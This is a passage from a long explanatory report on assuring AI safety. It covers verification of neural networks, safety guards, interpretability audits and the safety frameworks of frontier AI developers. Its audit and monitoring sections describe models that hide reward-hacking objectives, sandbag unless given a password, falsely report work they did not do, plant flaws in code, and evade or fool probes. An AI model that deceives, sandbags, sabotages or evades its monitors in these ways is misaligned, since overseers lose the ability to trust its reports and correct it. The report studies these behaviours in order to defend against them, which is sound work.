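Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training. The set for the 138-million-parameter network had only 18 problems, and the easiest altered a single pixel. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The researchers who proposed the transformer set had to use fewer layers and simplify the design. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the small language models in the experiments on rare failures, has about 8 billion parameters, more than 100,000 times as many as these transformers. The competition gives each tool one rented computer and usually no more than six hours per set. A wealthy developer could go further, but a larger budget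 doesn't help much when the number of cases keeps doubling.

Even a successful proof may not describe the running network exactly, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. Under earlier rules, one tool could prove a property and another could find a slight violation of it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026 that reduce but do not eliminate this problem.

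### Why nobody can prove that a model is harmless

Every property in the table compares numbers that the network receives or produces, but "harmless" is not defined that way. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, finds no single definition of safety. Participants' definitions ranged from a car never exceeding the speed limit to "bad things do not happen". They agreed that the same action can be trivial in one place and catastrophic in another. A robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

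"Harmless" is just as hard to specify for the coding agent. The same command to delete 10,000 old records is routine maintenance if the firm's policy requires it, but seriously harmful if a court has ordered the firm to keep them. Somebody would have to define harm for every command in every situation, including situations that depend on facts the agent never sees.

A developer could use another model's judgement as the specification, for example by requiring that a harm detector always score the agent's output below some limit. A proof would then show that the detector always approves, so the proof would be only as valuable as the detector. Proofs that small changes to a picture won't change its label have a similar weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby object that robustness differs from the accurate perception people want. The two transformers in the 2026 competition mislabel about four test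 pictures in ten, and such a proof would be just as valid for a wrong label.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues have proposed a more ambitious programme called guaranteed safe AI. Bloomfield and Rushby quote its aim as "high-assurance quantitative guarantees". A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a formal specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system's behaviour against both.

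A hypothetical reservoir shows how this could work. An AI system decides how much water to release over the next ten hours. The reservoir covers two square kilometres, the water is 3 metres below the top of the dam, and the world model assumes that at most 500 cubic metres flow in each second. If the system releases r cubic metres a second, the water rises by at most

(500 − r) × 36,000 seconds ÷ 2,000,000 square metres = 0.018 × (500 − r) metres.

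The release r must be at least 334 to keep the rise below 3 metres. The verifier accepts any plan that always releases at least that much and rejects the others. This check does not depend on how the AI system found the plan, so nobody has to understand the system's internal workings. If the inflow has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding 500, the guarantee holds with a probability of 99.99%.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI consider it promising and underexplored. It has a clear advantage over most corporate and national safety frameworks because it at least specifies what a convincing argument would look like. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that those frameworks rely on weak methods such as red-teaming and then adjust the model.

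Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless call the proposals speculative in their earlier report. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps and find only three in the programme: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying the system. The missing steps include analysing hazards, checking that the requirements deal with them, and assembling the overall assurance case. They consider the missing steps the most important and failure-prone, although they concede the programme may take them for granted.

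In the reservoir example, a plan that satisfies the specification might release so much water that it floods a campsite downstream. The verifier would accept the plan because the specification doesn't mention the campsite. The Singapore Consensus counts checking the specification as part of assurance, so by its standard this guarantee is incomplete.

The programme looks most feasible where physics or fixed rules limit what can happen, as at a reservoir. For the coding agent, a complete world model would have to include what the engineers intend and what customers will later do with the software. Nobody knows how to write or validate such a model.

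### If AI does the proving

AI could make proofs much less work to produce, because a sound checker examines the steps of a proof regardless of who wrote them. Tan makes the same point about engineering designs, where a deterministic check gives the same result whether a person or a model produced the design.

AI can help build verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to create a neural-network verifier called vibecheck in two months. It came second of 13 in the 2026 competition for such verifiers, ahead of tools from several established research groups.

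However, a verifier can report a property as proved without producing a proof that someone else can check. The competition gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. They reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a genuine counterexample, so a mistaken claim can go unnoticed. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for the network's most extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if none of them breaks it. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". An AI-written verifier would be easier to trust if it produced a full proof that a small, independent program could check, as some logic solvers already do.

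AI can also help with specifications. In a method Bloomfield and Rushby describe, a language model translates a requirement from ordinary language into formal notation. A verification tool analyses the result, and the model revises its translation until the tool finds nothing wrong. This catches contradictions and gaps, but the final translation may still differ from what people intended. For example, the tool might accept a definition of customer data that covers only whole database entries.

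Tan combined automatic checks with human judgement in the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. An AI system wrote a program to generate the spar's shape, and it passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses later looked favourable too, but the evidence that the calculation was detailed enough fell short of a standard set in advance, so the workflow referred those results to an engineer instead of passing them. This is a single study, and Tan also developed the framework it demonstrates, but it shows how a project can use automatic checks and still refer what they can't settle to a person.

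As proofs take less effort, writing the specification becomes a larger share of the work. The seL4 team needed about four person-months to write its main specification, less than 2% of the work on the proof. If AI reduced the rest of that work to a hundredth, the specification would account for about 60% of the total. A kernel is also comparatively easy to specify. Easier proofs will make more properties worth proving, but mainly those that people can already state precisely.

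### Putting the rigour into a guard

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers cannot currently assure an AI component by showing that it has no faults. They recommend treating the component as unreliable and surrounding it with simpler systems that catch its mistakes. A proof about a coding agent's model would have to cover every request anyone might make, while a guard only has to check one action at a time.

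Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. AI flies the aircraft, while a conventional navigation system tracks its position. If the aircraft is about to leave that airspace, a conventional guidance system takes over. Engineers can assure both conventional systems by ordinary methods because neither depends on why the AI chose its course.

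Designers can sometimes change the product to make such a guard possible. A driverless bus on public roads needs AI to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, but on a separate track it could run without sophisticated perception.

Nuclear power stations have several layers of control. An operational control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system steps in if conditions approach the edge of the safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if they go beyond it. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest assurance. The limitation system is still worth having because it makes disruptive emergency shutdowns rarer.

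### The arithmetic of a main system and a guard

Experiments have repeatedly shown that separately written programs do not fail independently. Some situations are harder than others, so the main system and the guard can both fail on the same ones. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act to prevent harm. If the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million demands. But suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the easy ones. Each still fails once in 1,000 demands overall, but both fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

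Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a valid way to multiply probabilities for the two channels. The work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B reactor, where a complex protection system with about 100,000 lines of code has a much simpler, hard-wired backup. They consider how likely the backup is to be imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand, rather than how often it fails.

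For harm to occur, the main system must fail and the guard must fail too. A perfect guard never fails, so the guard must be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then make a pessimistic assumption, that an imperfect guard fails every time the main system does. This gives

P(both fail) ≤ P(main system fails and guard is imperfect).

Whether the guard is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, and it does not change from one demand to the next. If we know the two probabilities, learning that the guard is imperfect tells us nothing more about whether the main system will fail on this particular demand. The two events are therefore independent, and we may multiply:

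P(both fail) ≤ 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

If a main system fails once in 1,000 demands and its guard has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the two together have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a given demand.

This can save a lot of testing. By the 3/n rule, the firm needs about 3,000 clean trials to show that its agent attempts a leak in fewer than one task in 1,000. It would need 300,000 trials to show by testing alone that fewer than one task in 100,000 ends in a leak. At $1 a trial, the difference is $297,000. If a contract or regulator requires the lower rate, the $127,000 guard is the better purchase. The firm would also have to repeat the tests each time the AI company updates the model, but the proof of the guard would still hold because it doesn't depend on the model.

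### What the bound assumes

The result of 10⁻⁵ averages two very different possibilities. At 200 tasks a day, with each task counted as a demand, it works out to about one leak in 500 days. But there is a 99% chance that the guard is perfect and never lets a leak through, and a 1% chance that it is imperfect and could let one through every five days. The firm should therefore keep watching for leaks even if it believes the calculation.

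The 1% is an expert's judgement. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple component that has been formally proved, thoroughly analysed and tested without failure, but they admit that nobody has experience in estimating such probabilities. So the most rigorous part of the system still depends on heuristic evidence. The claim is also fragile, because if testing or analysis finds a fault in the finished guard, they would replace the whole component rather than repair it and keep the old estimate.

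Both parts can also fail from a common cause, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a separate probability, for which they suggest 10⁻⁵. This doubles the original figure to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Even if improvements to the main system and the guard cut the original figure to 10⁻⁸, the total would remain just above 10⁻⁵. For the coding agent, a common cause could be a definition of customer data that omits error logs, if the firm used it both to instruct the agent and to design the guard.

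An assessor's doubts about the two parts may also be connected. Someone who sees the main system fail may wonder whether the developers understood the problem, and so trust the guard less. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, argue that the estimates for the two parts can be independent when they rest on different kinds of evidence, such as measurements for the main system and mathematical analysis for the guard. They argue this only for software that has to meet deadlines. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later returned to the problem of connected beliefs in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, so it would be unwise to treat it as solved.

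The calculation also assumes that demands arrive as they do in normal use. If an attacker can make the agent attempt a leak every time, the main system's failure probability rises from 10⁻³ to 1, and the bound rises to 10⁻², the chance that the guard is imperfect. The guard still gives substantial protection, but the agent's good behaviour in tests no longer adds any. The same is true if the model behaves well only during tests. A firm that worries about either danger should judge the guard as if it were the only protection.

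Finally, the guard needs the authority to act. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby recount that a computer responsible for moving fuel between the tanks had calculated the right commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer was designed to ignore its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check what matters for the whole aircraft, such as whether each engine has fuel, because a component can meet its own requirements while the aircraft is in danger.

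Giving a guard more authority also increases the harm from false alarms. A guard that can halt the agent at any time can halt it during a delicate database update. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the harm from unnecessary interventions to the harm from missed failures. For the firm, that includes the hours engineers lose when the guard blocks legitimate work.

### Where guards work and where they fail

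A guard works best when ordinary software can read every fact it needs, without interpreting what the agent is thinking or writing. A guard on network access needs the destination of a message. A guard on permissions checks who is asking, what they want to do and whether an engineer has approved it, and a computer can test every combination of these. An emergency stop needs only a signal from an authorised person.

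These guards can also collect evidence about the agent. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking lesser conditions that give early warning, such as whether a self-driving car always stays a metre away from pedestrians. The software firm could count how often the guard refuses a message. If the agent attempts a forbidden connection in one task out of 100, the firm's assumption of one in 1,000 is wrong, even though no data has escaped.

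The approach is harder to apply to self-driving cars. A conventional program can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything, but it needs an accurate picture of the road, which usually comes from AI. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018, its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, other and bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path, so a guard that relied on the same picture would not have helped.

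Emergency braking based on simple sensors avoids some of this dependence, but it covers only some accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby mention tests in which current systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against side collisions at junctions. This leaves them with a choice between crude guards that engineers can assure and more sophisticated ones that nobody can.

The same choice arises with the coding agent whenever harmful output looks ordinary. A guard can check that a message is going to a customer's approved address, but detecting another customer's details in the message requires understanding the text. The firm can sometimes replace such a property with a stricter one that is easier to check. For instance, the guard could block all outside messages for the rest of any task in which the agent has opened the customer database. It would then only have to check whether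 the agent had opened the database, but the agent could no longer look up online documentation while investigating a customer's problem.

No such substitute is available for courtesy, correct code or covert sabotage. A guard can keep the agent's code out of the live system until somebody approves it, but it cannot detect a planted flaw. A second language model reviewing the code would probably catch some flaws, but it would not justify the two-part calculation, because nobody could plausibly claim that the reviewer is perfect. The firm could not simply multiply the two models' failure rates either, because their errors may be correlated. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even among models from different companies. A second model can reduce the number of flaws that reach the human reviewers, much as the limitation system reduces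 the number of reactor shutdowns. But the power station has a proven shutdown system behind its limitation system, while the firm has nothing to catch the flaws its human reviewers miss.

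## What does examining a model's internals add, and what does it cost?

People who review the coding agent's work see only the code it wrote. If the agent planted a flaw on purpose, the calculations that produced the code may contain some trace of that purpose. Auditors with access to the model's internals can look for that trace.

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, often thousands per token. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, and the last layer determines which token the model is likely to write next. Auditors either read the activations or change them.

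### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, which average (1, 2) when the model answers honestly and (3, 2) when it lies. Only the first average differs, so a probe could flag any reply where the first number is above 2. A real probe multiplies each of an activation's thousands of numbers by a weight, adds up the results and flags the reply if the total is above a threshold. Software chooses the weights using examples that people have labelled.

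Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe one way to get such examples in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They told a model to play an honest or a dishonest character, added a true or false statement, and trained the probe to tell the two kinds of activations apart.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the labelled cases. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the probe detects lying rather than something that happened to accompany it in the examples. One check is to try the probe on kinds of lie that were not in its training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) sets up such a test, in which one of the unfamiliar lies is a model's denial that it knows an answer when the user has stated a harmful intent.

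### Sparse autoencoders

Auditors can only train a probe if they already know what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder may help when they don't. Models seem to represent more concepts than their activations have numbers, so each number helps represent several concepts. The autoencoder is a second neural network that is trained to approximate each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of candidate concepts.

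For example, suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (2, 2) can be described as twice the first entry plus twice the second, or as twice the third. Training favours short descriptions, so the autoencoder would use the third entry alone. A person or, often, another language model then reads the texts in which that entry is active and labels it. If most of them mention passwords, the label might be "passwords".

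Examining a model's internals can help auditors decide what to investigate. If a feature labeled "concealment" is active while the coding agent writes a routine change, somebody should read that change carefully. But the label is a guess, and the feature dictionary may have no entry for the concept that matters, so a search that finds nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing is there.

### Interventions

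Auditors can change a pattern in the activations to test whether it has any effect. In the two-number example, they could take the activation (3, 2) from a lying reply, subtract (2, 0) to get (1, 2), and see whether the reply becomes truthful. This is called steering. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, and ablation removes them.

Intervening on a model's internals can support a claim about cause and effect, at least for the inputs the auditors tried. It can also produce behaviour that the model would never show without the intervention. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they did not have.

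### Can auditors find a planted secret?

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested these tools on a model they had trained to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this objective. Reward hacking means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers intended. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it. According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to data.

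The result is encouraging, but four teams is a very small sample. The comparison also doesn't separate access to internals from access to data, so we can't tell how much the interpretability tools contributed.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, which Taylor and colleagues describe. One group prepared five models, two of which had been trained to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had not. A second group of three or four people had to say which models were underperforming. Unlike Anthropic's teams, they could lose by wrongly flagging a model.

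After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, the investigators classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one guilty model and accused all three innocent ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

The probes did better than this score suggests. One guilty model, Cedar, had learned to imitate a weaker model so well that its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. Its probe scores were clearly raised across many tests, but the investigators didn't trust them enough to act on them. They had some reason for doubt, because the other group had taught two of the models to overuse double negatives, a harmless habit that raised their probe scores. A third model looked suspicious only because the investigators had compared its scores with those from too few ordinary conversations.

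Training worked better. The investigators trained each model on a single correct answer to a test question, and Cedar's scores jumped, which convinced them that it had been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The same training would have exposed the other sandbagging model, but they ran out of time to try it on tests that involved tools. The training also raised the scores of one model that wasn't sandbagging by ten percentage points, so they continued to wrongly identify it as a sandbagger.

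Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the experiment many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

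With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Adding the best tool, in which another model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue, raised success to 58.0%. This tool uses only the target's outputs. Sparse autoencoders helped little, and steering towards honesty cut success to 22.3%. On the models hardest to audit, success averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

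Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. The agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in 8 with an autoencoder, but two of the tools that used only outputs each succeeded in 15. In another case, the autoencoder found entries about the format of programming puzzles. These suggested that the model faked its solutions to the puzzles, but the agent still failed to work out what the model was doing. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a human expert might have learned more from the same clue.

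These success rates also limit what a clean audit can show. Suppose the software firm thinks there is a 1% chance that its coding agent has a hidden aim. If an audit detects such aims 58% of the time and never flags a model without one, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.42%. If it detects them 22% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.78%. Both calculations overstate the benefit of a clean result, because Sheshadri and colleagues' agent knew that every model had something to find.

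### How well do deception probes work?

Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies with a 1% false-alarm rate. For sabotage, *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes beat every monitor that read only the text of a model's actions, at a fraction of the cost. It also warns that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use, and that a probe can be only as accurate as the model's own beliefs. If a coding agent introduces a flaw by mistake, a probe may have no deception to detect.

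Results on longer tasks are weaker. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and added obstacles or pressure. Some agents then reported work they hadn't done. The researchers trained a probe to recognise these false reports and tested it on 37 runs with a false report and 295 without.

| False alarms per ordinary turn | Runs with a false report that the probe caught |
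|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

The same probe scored 0.979 on a common measure called AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A probe can therefore score close to the maximum of 1 and still miss 30 of 37 bad runs at a strict threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) similarly warns that a score of 0.998 does not guarantee that a probe has identified malicious content.

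The false-alarm rates in the table are for single turns, but runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest runs, and a 5% rate would do so in 56%. The researchers also replayed the transcripts through a different model and read that model's activations, so the probe may have learned to detect text that looks like a false report rather than the original agent's intention to deceive.

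### Why almost every alarm can be false

Even the better results leave a serious difficulty when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose one response in 100,000 is bad, and a probe catches 95% of bad responses with a 1% false-alarm rate. Among 10 million responses:

- 100 are bad, and the probe flags 95 of them;
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the probe flags 99,999 of them.

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half the alarms to be real. By the 3/n rule, confirming a rate that low would take 300,000 harmless responses without a false alarm, about a thousand times the number of honest runs in Zhang and colleagues' test.

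The total number of alarms is no more informative. With no bad responses, the probe would raise about 100,000 alarms, and the 100 bad ones add only 94. Chance could easily move the total by 300, so the firm could not use the count to argue that sabotage is absent.

The probe is still useful as a filter because it has reduced 10 million responses to about 100,000. If a slower check then removes 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases, about 1,000 false alarms and 86 real cases will remain, few enough for people to review by hand. This assumes that the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe.

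### Are sparse autoencoders worse than probes?

Researchers had high hopes for sparse autoencoders because they seemed to offer a general inventory of a model's concepts. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which they did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and at least one in which they did no better than random baselines. Other studies found that steering models with the features they learn was fragile, and that automatically labelled features were poor at detecting deception. Google DeepMind has since moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards more practical methods.

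A likely reason is that the autoencoder's short description leaves out part of the activation, while a probe can use all of it. Auditors who have labelled examples of what they fear should therefore start with a probe. These comparisons are less informative about searching for an unknown problem, because nobody can train a probe for it, but the AuditBench results give little reason to expect much from autoencoders there either.

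### What does internal evidence cost?

Expert labour is a large part of the cost of an audit. The two phases of the British game took 240 person-hours, not counting the time the investigators spent preparing their methods. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is $36,000. If the firm thinks a hidden aim is 1% likely, and an audit at this price has a 58% chance of finding the aim if it exists, the audit pays for itself only if finding the aim would avert a loss of more than $6.2 million. With a 22% chance of finding it, the loss would have to exceed $16 million. A company that supplies the same model to thousands of customers could justify the expense much more easily than the software firm.

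The firm also couldn't carry out the audit, because it rents its model. Auditors need the model's weights, or a developer who will run the analysis for them. Developers guard the weights closely, since anyone who copied them could run the model. One compromise is a secure enclave, a protected computer where outsiders can run agreed tests but can't copy the weights. Seth and Sankarapu think enclaves can already handle probes and small patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not full patching on models with more than 400 billion.

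Running a probe takes very little computing. For an activation with 8,000 numbers, a probe does 8,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 70 billion parameters does roughly 70 billion. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that probes need so little computing because they reuse activations the model has already computed, whereas a text classifier has to process the whole output with another language model.

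A complete monitoring system is far more expensive. In August 2026, after an unmonitored model broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot between workloads.

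The system begins with classifiers that read the activations at every token the model writes. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning at greater length. The 20% covers all these stages, and most of it presumably goes to the investigators. False alarms can also interrupt work, because OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

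### Who can look inside?

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would admit staff from four outside organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Goodfire's interpretability researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observes that this looks much like contract work, since the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can sample versions of the model saved during training.

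The other two projects give an idea of the labour involved. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months, or two person-years, investigating whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who say the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.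 In September, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which pilots of six weeks or four months can't provide.

### Is internal evidence necessary, or too immature?

Some researchers think only internal evidence can support certain claims that a system lacks something, such as a hidden objective. Tests cannot reveal an objective that a model always conceals, but its activations might. For example, Cedar's probe scores were elevated even though its transcripts looked innocent.

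Sceptics reply that the tools are too unreliable to support a claim that lives or large sums depend on. Harmless behaviour sets off probes, autoencoders miss things, and auditors can't tell from a clean result whether the model is safe or the tool has failed. A developer could even train a model so that its activations pass a known probe, without making it any safer.

Seth and Sankarapu consider internal evidence necessary for claims about hidden objectives but not yet sufficient. They propose voluntary trials that combine a probe, a patching experiment and a comparison of the model before and after safety training, in the hope that the three methods won't all fail in the same way.

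The proposal has two weaknesses. It requires an AUROC of at least 0.95, which Zhang and colleagues' probe would meet even though the probe caught fewer than a fifth of the bad runs at its strictest threshold. It also covers only claims that outsiders can check on a set of test cases, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The proposal would therefore produce useful experience with the tools but would not establish that a model has no hidden objective.

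Internal evidence doesn't seem to be the only way to uncover what a model is hiding. In the British game, the investigators exposed Cedar by training it on one correct answer and watching its test scores rise. This required access to the weights, but they didn't have to interpret any activations. In AuditBench, the best tools used only the models' outputs. However, researchers had planted the secrets in both experiments, and any of these methods might work differently on a hidden aim that arose naturally.

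The sceptics are right that nobody should rely on internal evidence alone for a high-stakes claim that a model lacks some property. But the software firm can benefit from a fallible probe without making such a claim. Suppose the AI company runs a probe that flags half of all sabotaged changes and 2% of honest ones. At 200 changes a day, engineers would have about four flagged changes to review, and these would include, on average, half of any planted flaws. Four changes chosen at random would include only 2%. The engineers should still review some unflagged changes at random to learn how much the probe misses.

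## How do AI companies and regulators decide which dangers get the strongest evidence?

The companies that develop the most capable models can afford far better evidence than the software firm can, but they have far more dangers to consider. Many have written a policy for choosing among these dangers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published such a policy by August 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Sixteen companies had promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more made the same promise later.

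A typical policy names a few catastrophic dangers and sets a capability threshold for each, which is the level of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards or better evidence. If a model knows too little to help anyone make a biological weapon, the developer can show this by testing what the model knows. Once the model knows enough to help, the developer has to show that its safeguards will work against people who try to get around them, which is much harder. Governments have since written parts of this approach into law.

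### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an explicit rule for deciding which dangers to track closely. A danger must meet all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can trace how an advanced model would lead to the harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI has or can build tests that closely follow a model's ability to cause it.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
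- **Net new:** the same people could not have done it on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

Three dangers qualify, namely biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

Severity and irremediability are familiar reasons for demanding better evidence. In the loss formula, the fifth criterion mostly selects harms with a large K, the part of the loss that faster detection cannot reduce. Measurability depends on how good the tests are, not on how bad the harm would be. OpenAI has a practical reason for including it, since a threshold that nobody can measure will never trigger anything. But it also means that a grave danger can fail to get the closest attention because it is hard to test for.

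OpenAI puts such dangers in a second group, called research categories, for which it is developing definitions and tests. One category is "undermining safeguards", which includes planting weaknesses in code meant to keep a model in check. This is close to the covert sabotage that worries the software firm. If a model reaches a threshold for one of the three tracked dangers, OpenAI's case for its safeguards is supposed to hold up against any ability or tendency to undermine them that OpenAI has discovered. A model that was good at sabotage but mediocre at biology, hacking and AI research would not trigger this requirement.

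Sandbagging is another research category. OpenAI plans to respond to it either by finding a testing method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored. The upper bound matters more now that the company doubts it could catch its Astra model sandbagging covertly.

Each tracked danger has two thresholds:

| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the engineering of a biological threat without human help |
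| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

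When a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it against theft during development. For the first two dangers, OpenAI also needs strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. For cyberattacks, it must add safeguards against misalignment before large numbers of its own staff use the model. At Critical, it needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The 2025 framework did not specify those safeguards, but it required OpenAI to halt further development of any model that reached Critical until the company had specified them.

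In September 2026, sooner than many people expected, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold, for cyberattacks, and described the safeguards it would need. OpenAI therefore seems to have settled its strictest standard when it already had a model that the standard would apply to. This timing let engineers design the safeguards around abilities they had measured, but it also gave the company a commercial reason to choose a standard it could meet quickly.

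At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and no outsider has to agree that the evidence is good enough.

### From thresholds to stages

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, and Constantin reports that outside organisations will be involved. The 2025 version still appears to be in force, and OpenAI used its thresholds to judge Astra. People also disagree about who applies the framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains.

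Release thresholds do little about a model that causes harm before its release, as one of OpenAI's research models did in July 2026. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a frontier training run would need safety documents to continue, whatever the model had scored on tests of dangerous skills. The documents would cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of incidents of model misbehavior. OpenAI is still writing the framework that would make this a formal requirement.

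In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages. The company relies on different protections at each one, as summarised in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026):

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
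| External deployment | The public uses it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

Before a model moves to the next stage, OpenAI requires it to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. Staff can't use the model for ordinary work until OpenAI has tested its alignment (whether the model itself behaves as its developers intend) and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Some of these tests replay records of the company's own programming work. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and reviews the alerts that monitors raised during internal use. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

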